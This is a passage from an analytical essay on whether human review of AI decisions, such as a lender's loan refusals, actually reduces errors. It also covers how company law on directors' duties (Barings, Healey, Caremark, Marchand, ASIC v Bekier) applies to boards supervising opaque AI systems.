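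### Experts in their own jobs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. Expertise seems to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent in the studies where experts did tasks resembling their real work.

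*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run during a real admissions cycle at a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that disagreed about more than 70% of the applicants, and chose at random which model's score to display. Showing the higher of the two scores did not noticeably improve an applicant's chances.

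The officers were evidently not just following the score. But admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer, so the experiment could not test whether the officers caught errors. Officers who never looked at the score would have produced the same result.

Lee and colleagues also summarise field studies with mixed results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened child-welfare calls reduced the gap between Black and white children in the rate of cases taken further from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Another study found that hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though departing from it required a supervisor's approval. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation and impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a study of 62 judges in which some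 outperformed the algorithm, so choosing the right reviewers may matter as much as requiring review. Those judges may have been better at picking out relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

### What researchers knew before 2025

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do well when the human alone was better than the AI, and badly when the AI was better. This is a problem for laws that require human supervision of critical decisions, because companies usually adopt a system they believe is better than their staff.

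A 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect than most. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures do not predict how radiologists perform in a clinic, because the researchers made up the suggestions and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

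In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the promise of oversight helps governments justify using flawed algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Later experiments give his first argument considerable support, although the child-welfare studies are exceptions. His proposal is sensible even if most reviewers turn out to be good at catching errors, because agencies could then easily produce the evidence.

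### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial. In the trial, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had the usual Swedish procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (*Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, The ASCO Post). In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the AI also marked suspicious areas (Lund University).

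Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the group without AI. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the AI group did not raise more false alarms, according to epocrates. HealthDay (2026) reports that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group, or roughly 82 women against 93. This difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse. Earlier results reported by ecancer showed that the procedure cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

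The AI showed the radiologists where to look and which women needed a second reader, but a specialist still read every mammogram. The lender's reviewers, by contrast, receive a finished recommendation and must find a reason to reject it.

The radiologists also had the main evidence in front of them and years of practice at reading it. A radiologist can quickly check an AI mark on an image by looking at the spot. Screening programmes also find out about many of their mistakes through biopsies and cancers that appear later. The lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its reviewers get little feedback.

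The trial compared two ways of organising the work, neither of which used AI alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught or whether they improved its results. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* gives more direct evidence. In that trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a language model's responses. They usually identified the fabrications, and they made fewer errors overall with the model's help. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it would leave out any fabrications they didn't notice.

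### Cigna and Robodebt

Outside trials, human review can be very brief. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine tests and denied nobody care because it took place after treatment.

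The Cigna figures show that a qualified professional can sign a decision without reviewing it. They do not show how many rejections were wrong, since a mismatch may often have been a good reason not to pay. They are also not evidence of automation bias, because a doctor who never opens the file has not weighed a recommendation against other evidence. Better training or a clearer screen would not have helped.

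Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human checking. Staff had previously investigated differences between the income that welfare recipients reported and their tax records, for example by obtaining payslips from employers. The new system spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and left the recipient to disprove the resulting debt. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have been earning all year. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A judge later found that it had claimed about A$1.76 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people.

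Robodebt shows how far a single mistake can spread when nobody looks at the evidence, but it is weaker support for reviewing every case. The fault was in the method, a simple calculation rather than AI, and a competent test on a few hundred files would have exposed it before the first letter went out. Reviewers instructed to accept averaged income would have approved the same debts.

### When review does more good than harm

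Suppose, for illustration, that the lender's reviewers check all 30,000 recommended refusals. They reverse 40% of the 1,500 wrong refusals, which fixes 600 errors, but they also reverse 2% of the 28,500 correct ones, which adds 570 mistaken approvals. The lender ends up with 30 fewer errors than it would have without review. The reviews cost $450,000 a year, or $15,000 for each net error removed.

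If the developer improves the system so that only 1% of its refusals are wrong, the same reviewers fix 120 of the 300 wrong refusals and wrongly overturn 594 of the 29,700 correct ones. The lender now has 474 more errors than it would without review. The reviewers are no worse than before, but they have fewer wrong refusals to fix and more correct ones to overturn.

The break-even point follows from three quantities. Let $p$ be the share of refusals that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong refusals that reviewers reverse, and $f$ the share of correct refusals that they reverse. For every refusal reviewed, they fix $pd$ errors on average and add $(1-p)f$. Setting the two equal gives

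$$p = \frac{f}{d + f}$$

With $d = 0.40$ and $f = 0.02$, the break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%. The lender's 5% error rate is just above that. Halving the rate of mistaken reversals to 1% or doubling the detection rate to 80% would lower the break-even rate to 2.4%. If reviewers reverse files at random, $d$ equals $f$, so they do more good than harm only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

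This treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which few people would accept. A wrongly refused applicant may lose a flat or the car she needs for work, while a wrongly approved one may default, which costs the lender money and damages her credit record. If a wrong refusal is $w$ times as bad as a wrong approval, the break-even point becomes $f / (wd + f)$. The table shows the net benefit of reviewing all 30,000 refusals, in units of the less serious error.

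| Share of refusals that are wrong | Errors fixed | Errors added | Net benefit, errors equally bad | Net benefit, wrong refusal five times as bad | Net benefit, wrong approval five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 594 | −474 | +6 | −2,850 |
| 3% | 360 | 582 | −222 | +1,218 | −2,550 |
| 5% | 600 | 570 | +30 | +2,430 | −2,250 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 540 | +660 | +5,460 | −1,500 |
| Break-even point | | | 4.8% | 1.0% | 20% |

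The choice of weights can therefore matter more than the quality of the reviewers. The lender bears much of the loss from a wrong approval and very little of the loss from a wrong refusal, so if it chooses the weights, it will tend to conclude that review is not worthwhile. A legislature that requires review of refusals in effect gives more weight to the applicant's loss.

The formula also assumes that the detection rate stays the same as the system improves, but people are worse at finding things that are rare. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If loan reviewers behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of the errors as the system improves, which is a second reason that review becomes less useful.

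### Remedies

The most promising remedy is to review only the refusals most likely to be wrong. Suppose the lender can identify 6,000 refusals, such as those of self-employed applicants or people close to the cut-off, that contain half of the errors, so that one in eight is wrong. Reviewers with the same skills would fix 300 errors and add 105, a net gain of 195, for a fifth of the cost of reviewing everything. In the other 24,000 files they would also fix 300 errors but add 465, a net loss of 165, which is why reviewing everything gained only 30.

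This works only if the lender can tell which refusals are doubtful. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. Its experiment routed outputs using scores that nobody had validated as a measure of confidence. A system that misreads every agency nurse's payslips, but assigns high confidence to those readings, would send none of those cases to a reviewer. The lender therefore also needs someone to check a random sample of the cases the system doesn't send to reviewers.

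Selective review can also create new errors. In medicine, an AI system can withhold its prediction when it is uncertain and leave the decision to the clinician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall...* (2025) reports that this also increases false negatives. In lending, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that reviewers who receive uncertain approvals may turn them into refusals, and may do so more often for applicants from a disadvantaged group. The lender could avoid this by sending reviewers only recommended refusals, but then they would not catch wrong approvals.

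Another remedy is to ask reviewers to decide before they see the output. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but some over-reliance remains. The dermatology physicians had all recorded their own answers first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. The main benefit may be the record, because the lender can see each time a reviewer changed her mind and check whether she or the model was right.

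Reviewers may also do better if they can see which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had deliberate errors in the advice. Half of the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Much of the gain may have come from the other models detecting the errors, and it would shrink if all the models made the same mistake. A lender in Colorado would also have to consider the state's ban on AI assistance in reviews that applicants request.

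Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring overrides, since people sometimes use them to discriminate. The lender could require a second reviewer to agree independently before it reverses a refusal. If the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, they would fix 240 errors and add about 11, for a net gain of 229, compared with 30 for a single reviewer. But 360 wrongly refused applicants whom a single reviewer would have approved would stay refused. The single reviewer is better if a wrong refusal is more than about one and a half times as bad as a wrong approval. A second reviewer also helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Checking a sample of reversals afterwards would reveal biased reviewers without delaying anyone's loan.

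Planting errors lets the lender measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, and it may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. For the break-even calculation, the lender also needs to know how often reviewers overturn correct refusals and how often the system is wrong. It can estimate both by having experts re-examine random samples.

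The samples have to be large. If experts find 20 wrong refusals among 400, the true error rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. That range includes the break-even point of 4.8%, so the lender would not know whether its reviewers were helping.

### What review can achieve without better accuracy

Even if reviewing every refusal barely reduces errors, supervision can still serve some of its other purposes, especially protecting the applicant's right to contest a decision. Suppose 1,200 of the 30,000 refused applicants (4%) ask for a review, including 20% of the 1,500 who were wrongly refused. Then 300 of the 1,200 refusals are wrong, and reviewers with the same skills correct 120 errors and introduce 18 new ones. If all refused applicants are equally likely to ask, reviewers correct 24 errors and introduce 23, so accuracy hardly changes. In both cases, applicants can supply documents that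 the system never had, which should help reviewers find more of the errors, and they get an answer from someone who can change the result.

Review can also reveal faults that affect many people. If reviewers note in 30 files that the system misread agency payslips, the lender can have the fault corrected for all later applicants. Someone should check the notes first, because in the original example only 600 of the 1,170 reversals were right.

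A manager can answer for the system's continued use without reading individual files if they know the measured error rates and can suspend the system.

Respect for the applicant may conflict with accuracy. If only 1% of refusals are wrong, having these reviewers consider each one would give every refused applicant some human attention but produce 474 additional errors. Most of these would be loans to people who did not meet the lender's standards, some of whom would be unable to repay. A legislature might reasonably require human decisions anyway, but it would have to defend the rule on grounds of respect rather than accuracy.

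## What company law already demands of directors

The lender's directors answer for its business decisions, including how much it spends on reviewers, how it weighs a wrong refusal against a wrong approval, and whether it keeps the system at all. Company law governed how directors make and supervise such decisions long before there were statutes on AI. Directors owe their duties under company law to the company, not to its customers. An applicant who loses a flat because of a wrong refusal usually cannot sue them, and her loss matters to their duties mainly because it could expose the lender to a fine, a lawsuit or damage to its reputation.

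### What a board can delegate

A board cannot decide 100,000 loan applications itself, so it delegates lending to the chief executive, who delegates it to a credit department. Directors may delegate most of a company's work in this way, but they keep a *non-delegable duty* to supervise it.

An English judge explained this duty after the collapse of Barings, a London bank, in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had reported large profits from supposedly low-risk trades while hiding losses of more than £800 million. The judge disqualified three former directors. He held that directors may trust competent subordinates to a reasonable extent, but must supervise them and know enough about the business to do so. Leeson's superiors had not understood how he could make so much money at so little risk and had not insisted on finding out.

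Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 also requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so they may take advice but must decide for themselves whether to follow it. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, cites an English ruling that a director must not let a dominant colleague "bamboozle" him into giving up this responsibility. Bell thinks a confident-sounding AI system could have the same effect.

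Bell's example is Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm that gave an algorithm called Vital a place on its board in 2014. Vital had no vote, but the managing director said the board had agreed not to invest unless Vital's analysis supported the decision. Bell finds this near-veto hard to reconcile with a board's duty to decide collectively. The lender's directors would have the same problem if they agreed never to launch a loan product unless the system's output supported it.

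In Australia, section 198D of the Corporations Act lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". Bell concludes that they cannot delegate to an AI system, because it is not a person. A lender's board would have to delegate to a person, such as its head of credit. Under section 190, the directors would be responsible for what that person did unless they believed in good faith and on reasonable grounds that the person was reliable, competent and would respect the directors' legal duties. To avoid responsibility, they must also have made proper inquiries if the circumstances called for them.

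### How much care directors owe

Section 174 of the UK Act sets a minimum standard of care, skill and diligence for anyone in the director's role, and raises it for directors with more knowledge or experience. A court would therefore expect more from a former data scientist on the lender's board than from a retired shopkeeper, but the shopkeeper could not excuse herself by saying she knew nothing about lending.

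Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors to act with the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use with the same position and responsibilities in the same company. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the auditors had missed the error, but the court held that the directors should have noticed it, because they had enough information about the debts and approving the accounts was their own job. The judge said that directors must take an intelligent interest in the information they receive and question it, though they do not need "infinite knowledge or ability". He found that the non-executive directors had breached their duty but did not fine or ban them.

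German law makes it easier to sue directors by reversing part of the burden of proof. Once the company has shown a loss and conduct that might be a breach, members of the management board must prove that they acted with proper care. They are not liable if they could reasonably believe that they had adequate information and were acting for the company's benefit. A separate supervisory board appoints and monitors them but may not run the company.

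In South Africa, the Companies Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary code called King V describes good practice. The country's Institute of Directors published the code in October 2025. The code makes a company's governing body responsible for overseeing technology, including AI, and leaves management to run it. Breaching the code does not in itself break the law, but a court may consult the code when deciding what a careful director would have done.

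### Oversight in Delaware

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, treats care and oversight separately. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court found that the directors of Trans Union had breached this duty by agreeing to sell the company at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk. The state legislature responded by letting companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did.

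That exemption does not cover the oversight duty, which comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. The judge said directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court limited liability to directors who "utterly" failed to set up such a system, or who had one and "consciously" failed to monitor it. The court treated either failure as disloyalty because liability requires directors to know that they are not doing their job. The shareholders lost because their bank, which had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions, did have a reporting system, and nothing showed that the directors had ignored its warnings.

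Shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell were more successful in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety, so the court let the claim proceed. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) sees this and later cases as a sign that Delaware courts have become more open to oversight claims about "mission critical" risks, those central to the business.

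Credit decisions are as central to a lender as food safety is to an ice cream maker. If the lender's refusals broke discrimination law and the board had never arranged to hear about the system's errors, the directors would be exposed to liability. But if the board received a page of figures each quarter, that would probably show that the directors had not "utterly" failed to set up a reporting system, even if they learned little from it. If the wrong refusals were lawful and merely unprofitable, the claim would be weaker still, because Delaware courts are reluctant to treat ordinary business risk as a failure of oversight. In 2009, a Delaware court rejected such a claim against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages.

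### Relying on officers, experts and AI

Directors could not do their job if they had to verify everything they were told, so company statutes protect them when they rely on others in good faith. Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law covers reliance on company records, reports from officers and employees, and outside experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. When a director relies on a competent employee or expert in good faith and independently assesses the advice, section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act presumes that the reliance was reasonable unless someone proves otherwise.

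Petrin argues that AI tools fall outside provisions of this kind, and Bell reads section 189 similarly, because the expert must be a person. This does not make relying on AI unlawful. A director can still argue that relying on it was careful, but would not have the statutory protection.

The gap may be small in practice, because the lender's directors would seldom consult the system themselves. They would read a report by the chief risk officer, who had used it. The law can protect directors who rely on an officer's report, and in Delaware the system's logs might count as company records. The directors' protection would then depend largely on whether they had good reason to trust the officer. Bell suggests they may also need good reason to think the officer uses AI competently.

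Petrin applies three conditions from the rules on expert advice to directors who use AI directly. Directors must use the output in good faith, make sure the question is within the tool's competence, and choose the tool with reasonable care. They must also compare the output with their own knowledge and other sources. If a director asked a general chatbot whether the lender treats agency nurses fairly, the answer would fail the competence condition because the chatbot has not been given the files. A model that forecasts defaults in a recession might pass if someone had tested it against earlier recessions.

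The analogy is weakest when directors need to question the adviser. An actuary can explain her assumptions, and she risks her professional standing if she gives advice outside her field. Germany's highest civil court held in 2011 that directors who rely on legal advice must check that it is plausible, which they can do only if they can follow the reasoning. Bell asks how a director could independently assess an AI output when nobody can know the data or reasoning behind it. Directors could instead assess the tool's record, such as how often the lender's system wrongly refuses applicants. That record is good evidence of how the system performs overall but not of whether any single output is right, so it is more useful to a board deciding whether to keep a lending system than to one acting on a single AI forecast.

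### When failing to use AI becomes a breach

Petrin expects that directors could also breach their duty by failing to use AI, once a particular use is commonplace and clearly produces much better results or efficiencies. He cites a suggestion that this will happen first in risk management and compliance, because companies already use AI widely there and the benefits tend to exceed the costs.

An older American case went further. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court ruled that an industry's usual practice does not determine what counts as reasonable care. By that reasoning, a company could be liable for failing to use a cheap, proven tool even if most of its industry does not use it yet. However, the case concerned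 a company's liability for lost cargo, and courts give directors more latitude.

Some scholars connect a duty to use AI with the *business judgment rule*, under which courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith business decisions. Bell quotes one who expects the rule's protection to depend increasingly on whether directors used every generative AI tool that could have added value. Bell thinks that requiring boards to consult everything AI could find is too prescriptive. Boards often decide under time pressure, and he would ask only whether they had enough reliable information.

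Bell's test seems better, because it depends on what the directors needed to know rather than on which products were on sale. It could still require AI in some cases. If the lender had 30,000 refusal files and software could find the misread payslips in an afternoon, directors who had received complaints from nurses would struggle to defend sampling 20 files by hand.

### The Star casino case

In December 2022, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, sued eleven current and former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a casino operator. The case is known as *ASIC v Bekier*, after Star's chief executive, Matthias Bekier. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court ruled on liability in March 2026 and on most of the penalties in June.

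Much of the case concerned Suncity, Star's largest *junket*. Junkets are businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos and often lend them money. ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* puts Star's turnover from Suncity at A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, up from A$2.1 billion two years earlier. Suncity had an exclusive gaming room, Salon 95, at Star's Sydney casino.

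By mid-May 2018, Bekier had an email containing what the judge called "alarming facts". In July he received the full report by the accounting firm KPMG, which showed that Star did not ask where junket operators and their funders got their money. Justice Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, notes that the papers for that month's board meeting mentioned Suncity and Salon 95 only once, in a report Bekier had written in May. Bekier should have told the board what he knew and recommended at least suspending business with Suncity until Star had satisfactory information about it. He failed again in August 2019, by which time he also knew of media allegations about the rival casino company Crown.

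The rest of the case concerned bank cards. China UnionPay prohibited the use of its cards for gambling, but Star let customers use them to gamble through terminals belonging to its bank, National Australia Bank. ASIC says customers obtained more than A$900 million through those terminals between 2013 and 2019. When the bank asked about the transactions, Star misled it. In March 2020, Bekier read a letter stating that the transactions had no gambling component. He knew this was false, but he did not ask to see what Star had told the bank.

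The other defendant who lost at trial was Paula Martin, the company secretary and general counsel, and later chief legal and risk officer. She had failed to inform and advise the board properly about Suncity, and had taken part in misleading the bank. Bekier had to pay A$700,000 and was banned from managing a company for six years, while Martin had to pay A$400,000 and was banned for seven. According to ASIC's *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*, both filed appeals in July 2026.

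Two other executives had admitted breaches before the trial. Gregory Hawkins paid A$180,000 and received an 18-month ban, and Harry Theodore paid A$60,000 and received a nine-month ban. Justice Lee called these settlements generous and said he would have fined Bekier more if he had not had to keep the outcomes in some proportion.

ASIC lost against all seven non-executive directors. The law firm Clayton Utz, in *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, explains that the directors were entitled to rely on Bekier and Martin to report serious risks, and neither had done so. Some of the relevant information was in the board papers, but sometimes in an appendix or understated in the chief executive's reports. Nothing had happened that should have made the directors stop trusting management.

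AAP's *Warning to boards as ex Star boss raked over the coals* reports that the judge nonetheless called some of the evidence presented for the directors "self-congratulatory" and noted that they had not pressed management on whether Star was acting lawfully and ethically. In his June judgment, he warned against reading the dismissal as approval of how the board had worked, and pointed out that the result depended on the particular breaches ASIC had alleged. ASIC did not appeal.

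### A duty without liability

The Star directors had a duty to supervise throughout, but they were not liable when supervision failed. Courts judge directors on what they knew or should have found out at the time, which Justice Lee called the "snapshot of knowledge and perspective then available" (The Nightly, *Court rules former Star Casino CEO Matt Bekier broke law*). Directors may rely on management without checking until they learn, or should have learned, something that would make a careful person suspicious.

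Suppose the lender's reviewers report that the system misreads agency payslips. On page 3 of the board papers, the chief risk officer says the system is "performing in line with expectations", and the reviewers' report appears on page 212. The directors approve another year's contract, and the lender later pays a large penalty over the refusals. Under the reasoning in *ASIC v Bekier*, the officer would be at greater risk of liability than the directors. If a newspaper had already reported the nurses' complaints, or the officer had mentioned them on page 3, the directors would have had a reason to ask questions and would be much easier to hold liable.

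Other cases limit how far directors can protect themselves by hearing as little as possible. Under *Marchand*, directors in Delaware can be liable if the board sets up no way of learning about a central risk. Under *Healey*, directors in Australia cannot rely entirely on others for a task that belongs to the board, such as approving the accounts. Bell thinks it arguable that a company's use of AI in its decisions now matters enough to require the board's own attention. If a court agreed, the lender's directors would find it harder to defend themselves by saying that they had trusted the chief risk officer.

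The directors could have a reporting system, read the main papers, ask reasonable questions and still not learn about the 1,500 wrong refusals. They would have done what the law requires, but nobody on the board would have controlled the outcome.

### What Justice Lee said about AI

Justice Lee also discussed directors' own use of AI, because Star's case had shown how easily directors can miss a warning in a large bundle of papers. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), recounts his complaint that the "modest bundle" boards once received has become "an electronic publishing project". Directors read what looks important, skim the rest, and assume that someone would have highlighted anything alarming.

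He did not accept the volume of papers as an excuse, because a board can control what it receives. Petrin reports that he saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI to navigate the papers and thought it might relieve some of the overload. But he warned against substituting AI summaries for careful reading, and said technology "cannot displace judgment". He also wanted boards to adopt formal policies on AI instead of ignoring its unofficial use.

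The law firm Maddocks reads the judgment more strictly and concludes that management should give directors papers they can digest without AI. That seems right as a default. A summariser might well have dropped the single reference to Salon 95 from the July 2018 papers, and if management had left a fact out, no summary could have restored it. But a director who had read the papers and then asked an AI tool to list every mention of Suncity over the past year would have been better placed to notice how little management was saying.

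These remarks did not affect the result. The breaches took place between 2018 and 2020, and the decision did not depend on anyone's use of AI. Petrin describes the remarks as *dicta*, comments that are not needed to decide the case and do not bind later courts. They still matter because, according to Petrin, this may be the first judgment to comment directly on how directors use AI, and because Bell has endorsed part of it.

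### Whether courts should still defer

Courts justify the business judgment rule mainly on the grounds that judges are not business experts and that directors who feared a lawsuit after every bad result would avoid worthwhile risks. Australia's version, section 180(2), protects directors who act in good faith for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest in the matter, inform themselves as far as they reasonably think appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests.

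The rule protects only decisions that directors have made. Bell cites a ruling that someone who never considered what safeguards to adopt has made no business judgment about them. If the lender's board had never discussed whether to let an AI system recommend refusals, the rule would not protect the directors for that failure. Bell also thinks it "extremely doubtful" that the rule would protect a director who simply adopted an AI recommendation, since the belief must be the director's own and rest on some reasoning.

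Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that courts defer to directors on the assumption that directors are the main authors of their decisions, even bad ones. That assumption becomes doubtful when an opaque system shapes the decision and the directors can neither understand nor seriously question it. Deference would then protect "abdication" instead of discretion. They would keep the business judgment rule, and they think deference remains justified where AI informs human judgment without replacing it. They also warn that the EU AI Act's documentation requirements could lead boards to produce records of oversight in place of actual judgment.

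Boards have always relied on expertise they lack. Few directors of an insurance company could rebuild its actuarial model, and few directors of an airline could certify an engine, yet courts still treat their decisions as their own. Montagnani and Passador accept that directors never had to perform every task behind a decision themselves, but they worry that AI may take over the judgment as well as the supporting analysis.

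The strength of this argument depends on what the board decided. The lender's directors would not judge individual applications even without AI. They decide whether to buy and keep the system, and they can do that competently if they know its error rates, its costs and the alternatives. In that case, opacity is one more risk to weigh, and the usual case for deference still holds. The argument is much stronger if the directors ask an AI system whether to buy a rival lender and follow its answer without being able to say why. They could at least have questioned a human adviser. A record of good predictions would help little if the system had never assessed a comparable purchase.

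### Questions no court has settled

When Petrin wrote in May 2026, Delaware's oversight duty was untested on AI, so it is uncertain what would count as a warning. A reviewer's report of 30 misread payslips looks like one, but an opaque system may show no sign of a fault until someone compares thousands of outcomes. Petrin notes that a breach is harder to prove when the harm was unforeseeable, and that lawsuits over similar harm elsewhere can put a board on notice. The directors would find it hard to ignore a judgment against another lender that used the same model.

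Bell's May 2026 lecture leaves open what happens when an Australian board delegates to a person who then lets AI do the work. A head of credit, for example, may be excellent at lending but poor at judging software, and section 190 does not specify which kind of competence the directors must have believed in. If she approves everything the system recommends, a court might decide that the board has in substance delegated to the system, which section 198D does not allow. Section 189 is also uncertain, because there is no settled test for how a director can independently assess an output whose reasoning nobody can see.

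The law is also unsettled on when a failure to use AI would breach the duty of care. A court would need evidence that the tool was available at the time, that it worked for this kind of decision, and that it would have changed what the directors did. The last may be the hardest to prove. Even an excellent AI tool for searching the board's papers would not have found what Bekier and Martin never told Star's directors.

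## Supervising a system the board cannot inspect

The lender's directors have to supervise a system whose reasons none of them can follow. A sceptic would argue that they cannot do it:

1. To supervise a decision, people must be able to judge whether it is right.
2. To judge it, they must see and follow the reasons for it.
3. The directors can neither see nor follow the reasons behind an opaque system's outputs.
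4. The directors therefore cannot supervise its decisions.

The third step is true of the lender. Appointing more technical directors would not change that, because the lender's own staff cannot see the system's reasons either. The second step is more doubtful. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They could judge the drug by what happened to their patients. Similarly, a nurse's payslips can show that she was wrongly refused.

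The usual reply to sceptics is that boards supervise systems through tests, limits and reports, and leave individual decisions to others. An airline's directors, for example, can insist on certified aircraft, read incident reports and ground the fleet. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology executive, applies this to AI in *Digital Governance After the AI Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog). He argues that under company law, directors are expected to make sure the company tests, monitors and retires its models properly, and that they add little by examining a model's inner workings.

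Governance scholars Nada Kakabadse and Andrew Kakabadse also warn in Board Agenda that every system contains choices about what counts as success and which risks are acceptable, and that a board can approve those choices without noticing them. Their example is a lending algorithm that disadvantages applicants from certain postcodes. Lawyers and committees may all have signed it off, yet the directors struggle to explain why they thought it was fair. Testing alone would not help them, because someone must first define what counts as an error. If the lender's own standards penalise a postcode, an audit against those standards will not count the penalty as an error.

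This is a good criticism of many boards, but it doesn't show that supervision is impossible. Directors don't need to understand the model to debate whether a postcode should count against an applicant, because that is a question about the lender's standards.

### What the comparison with medicines and aircraft requires

Directors can rely on tests of a medicine or an aircraft because several other conditions hold, and an AI system may not meet them.

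AI systems are often less stable than drugs. A tablet made next year contains the same ingredient as the tablets in the trial, so the trial results still apply. But Piernot and Ana Jankov point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that suppliers update or replace the AI models they host, and that even an unchanged model can behave differently when its inputs change. A system that the lender tested in spring may therefore behave differently in autumn.

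Someone other than the seller also has to test the system. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, American regulators had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. The airlines' directors relied on a certificate that was less independent than it looked. Most AI lending systems have no equivalent of an aviation authority, so a lender that accepts the developer's test results has less protection than those airlines had.

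Bad news has to reach people who can act on it, even when it embarrasses the person reporting it. The board also needs a way to stop the system without halting the business that relies on it. An airline that grounds one type of aircraft can move some passengers to another, but a lender that switches off its AI system with no other way to assess applications would have to stop lending.

The sceptic is therefore right about a board that lacks these things. If the developer changes the model without notice, supplies the only test results and runs the lender's only system, the directors may discuss AI every month and still not be supervising the system.

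### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

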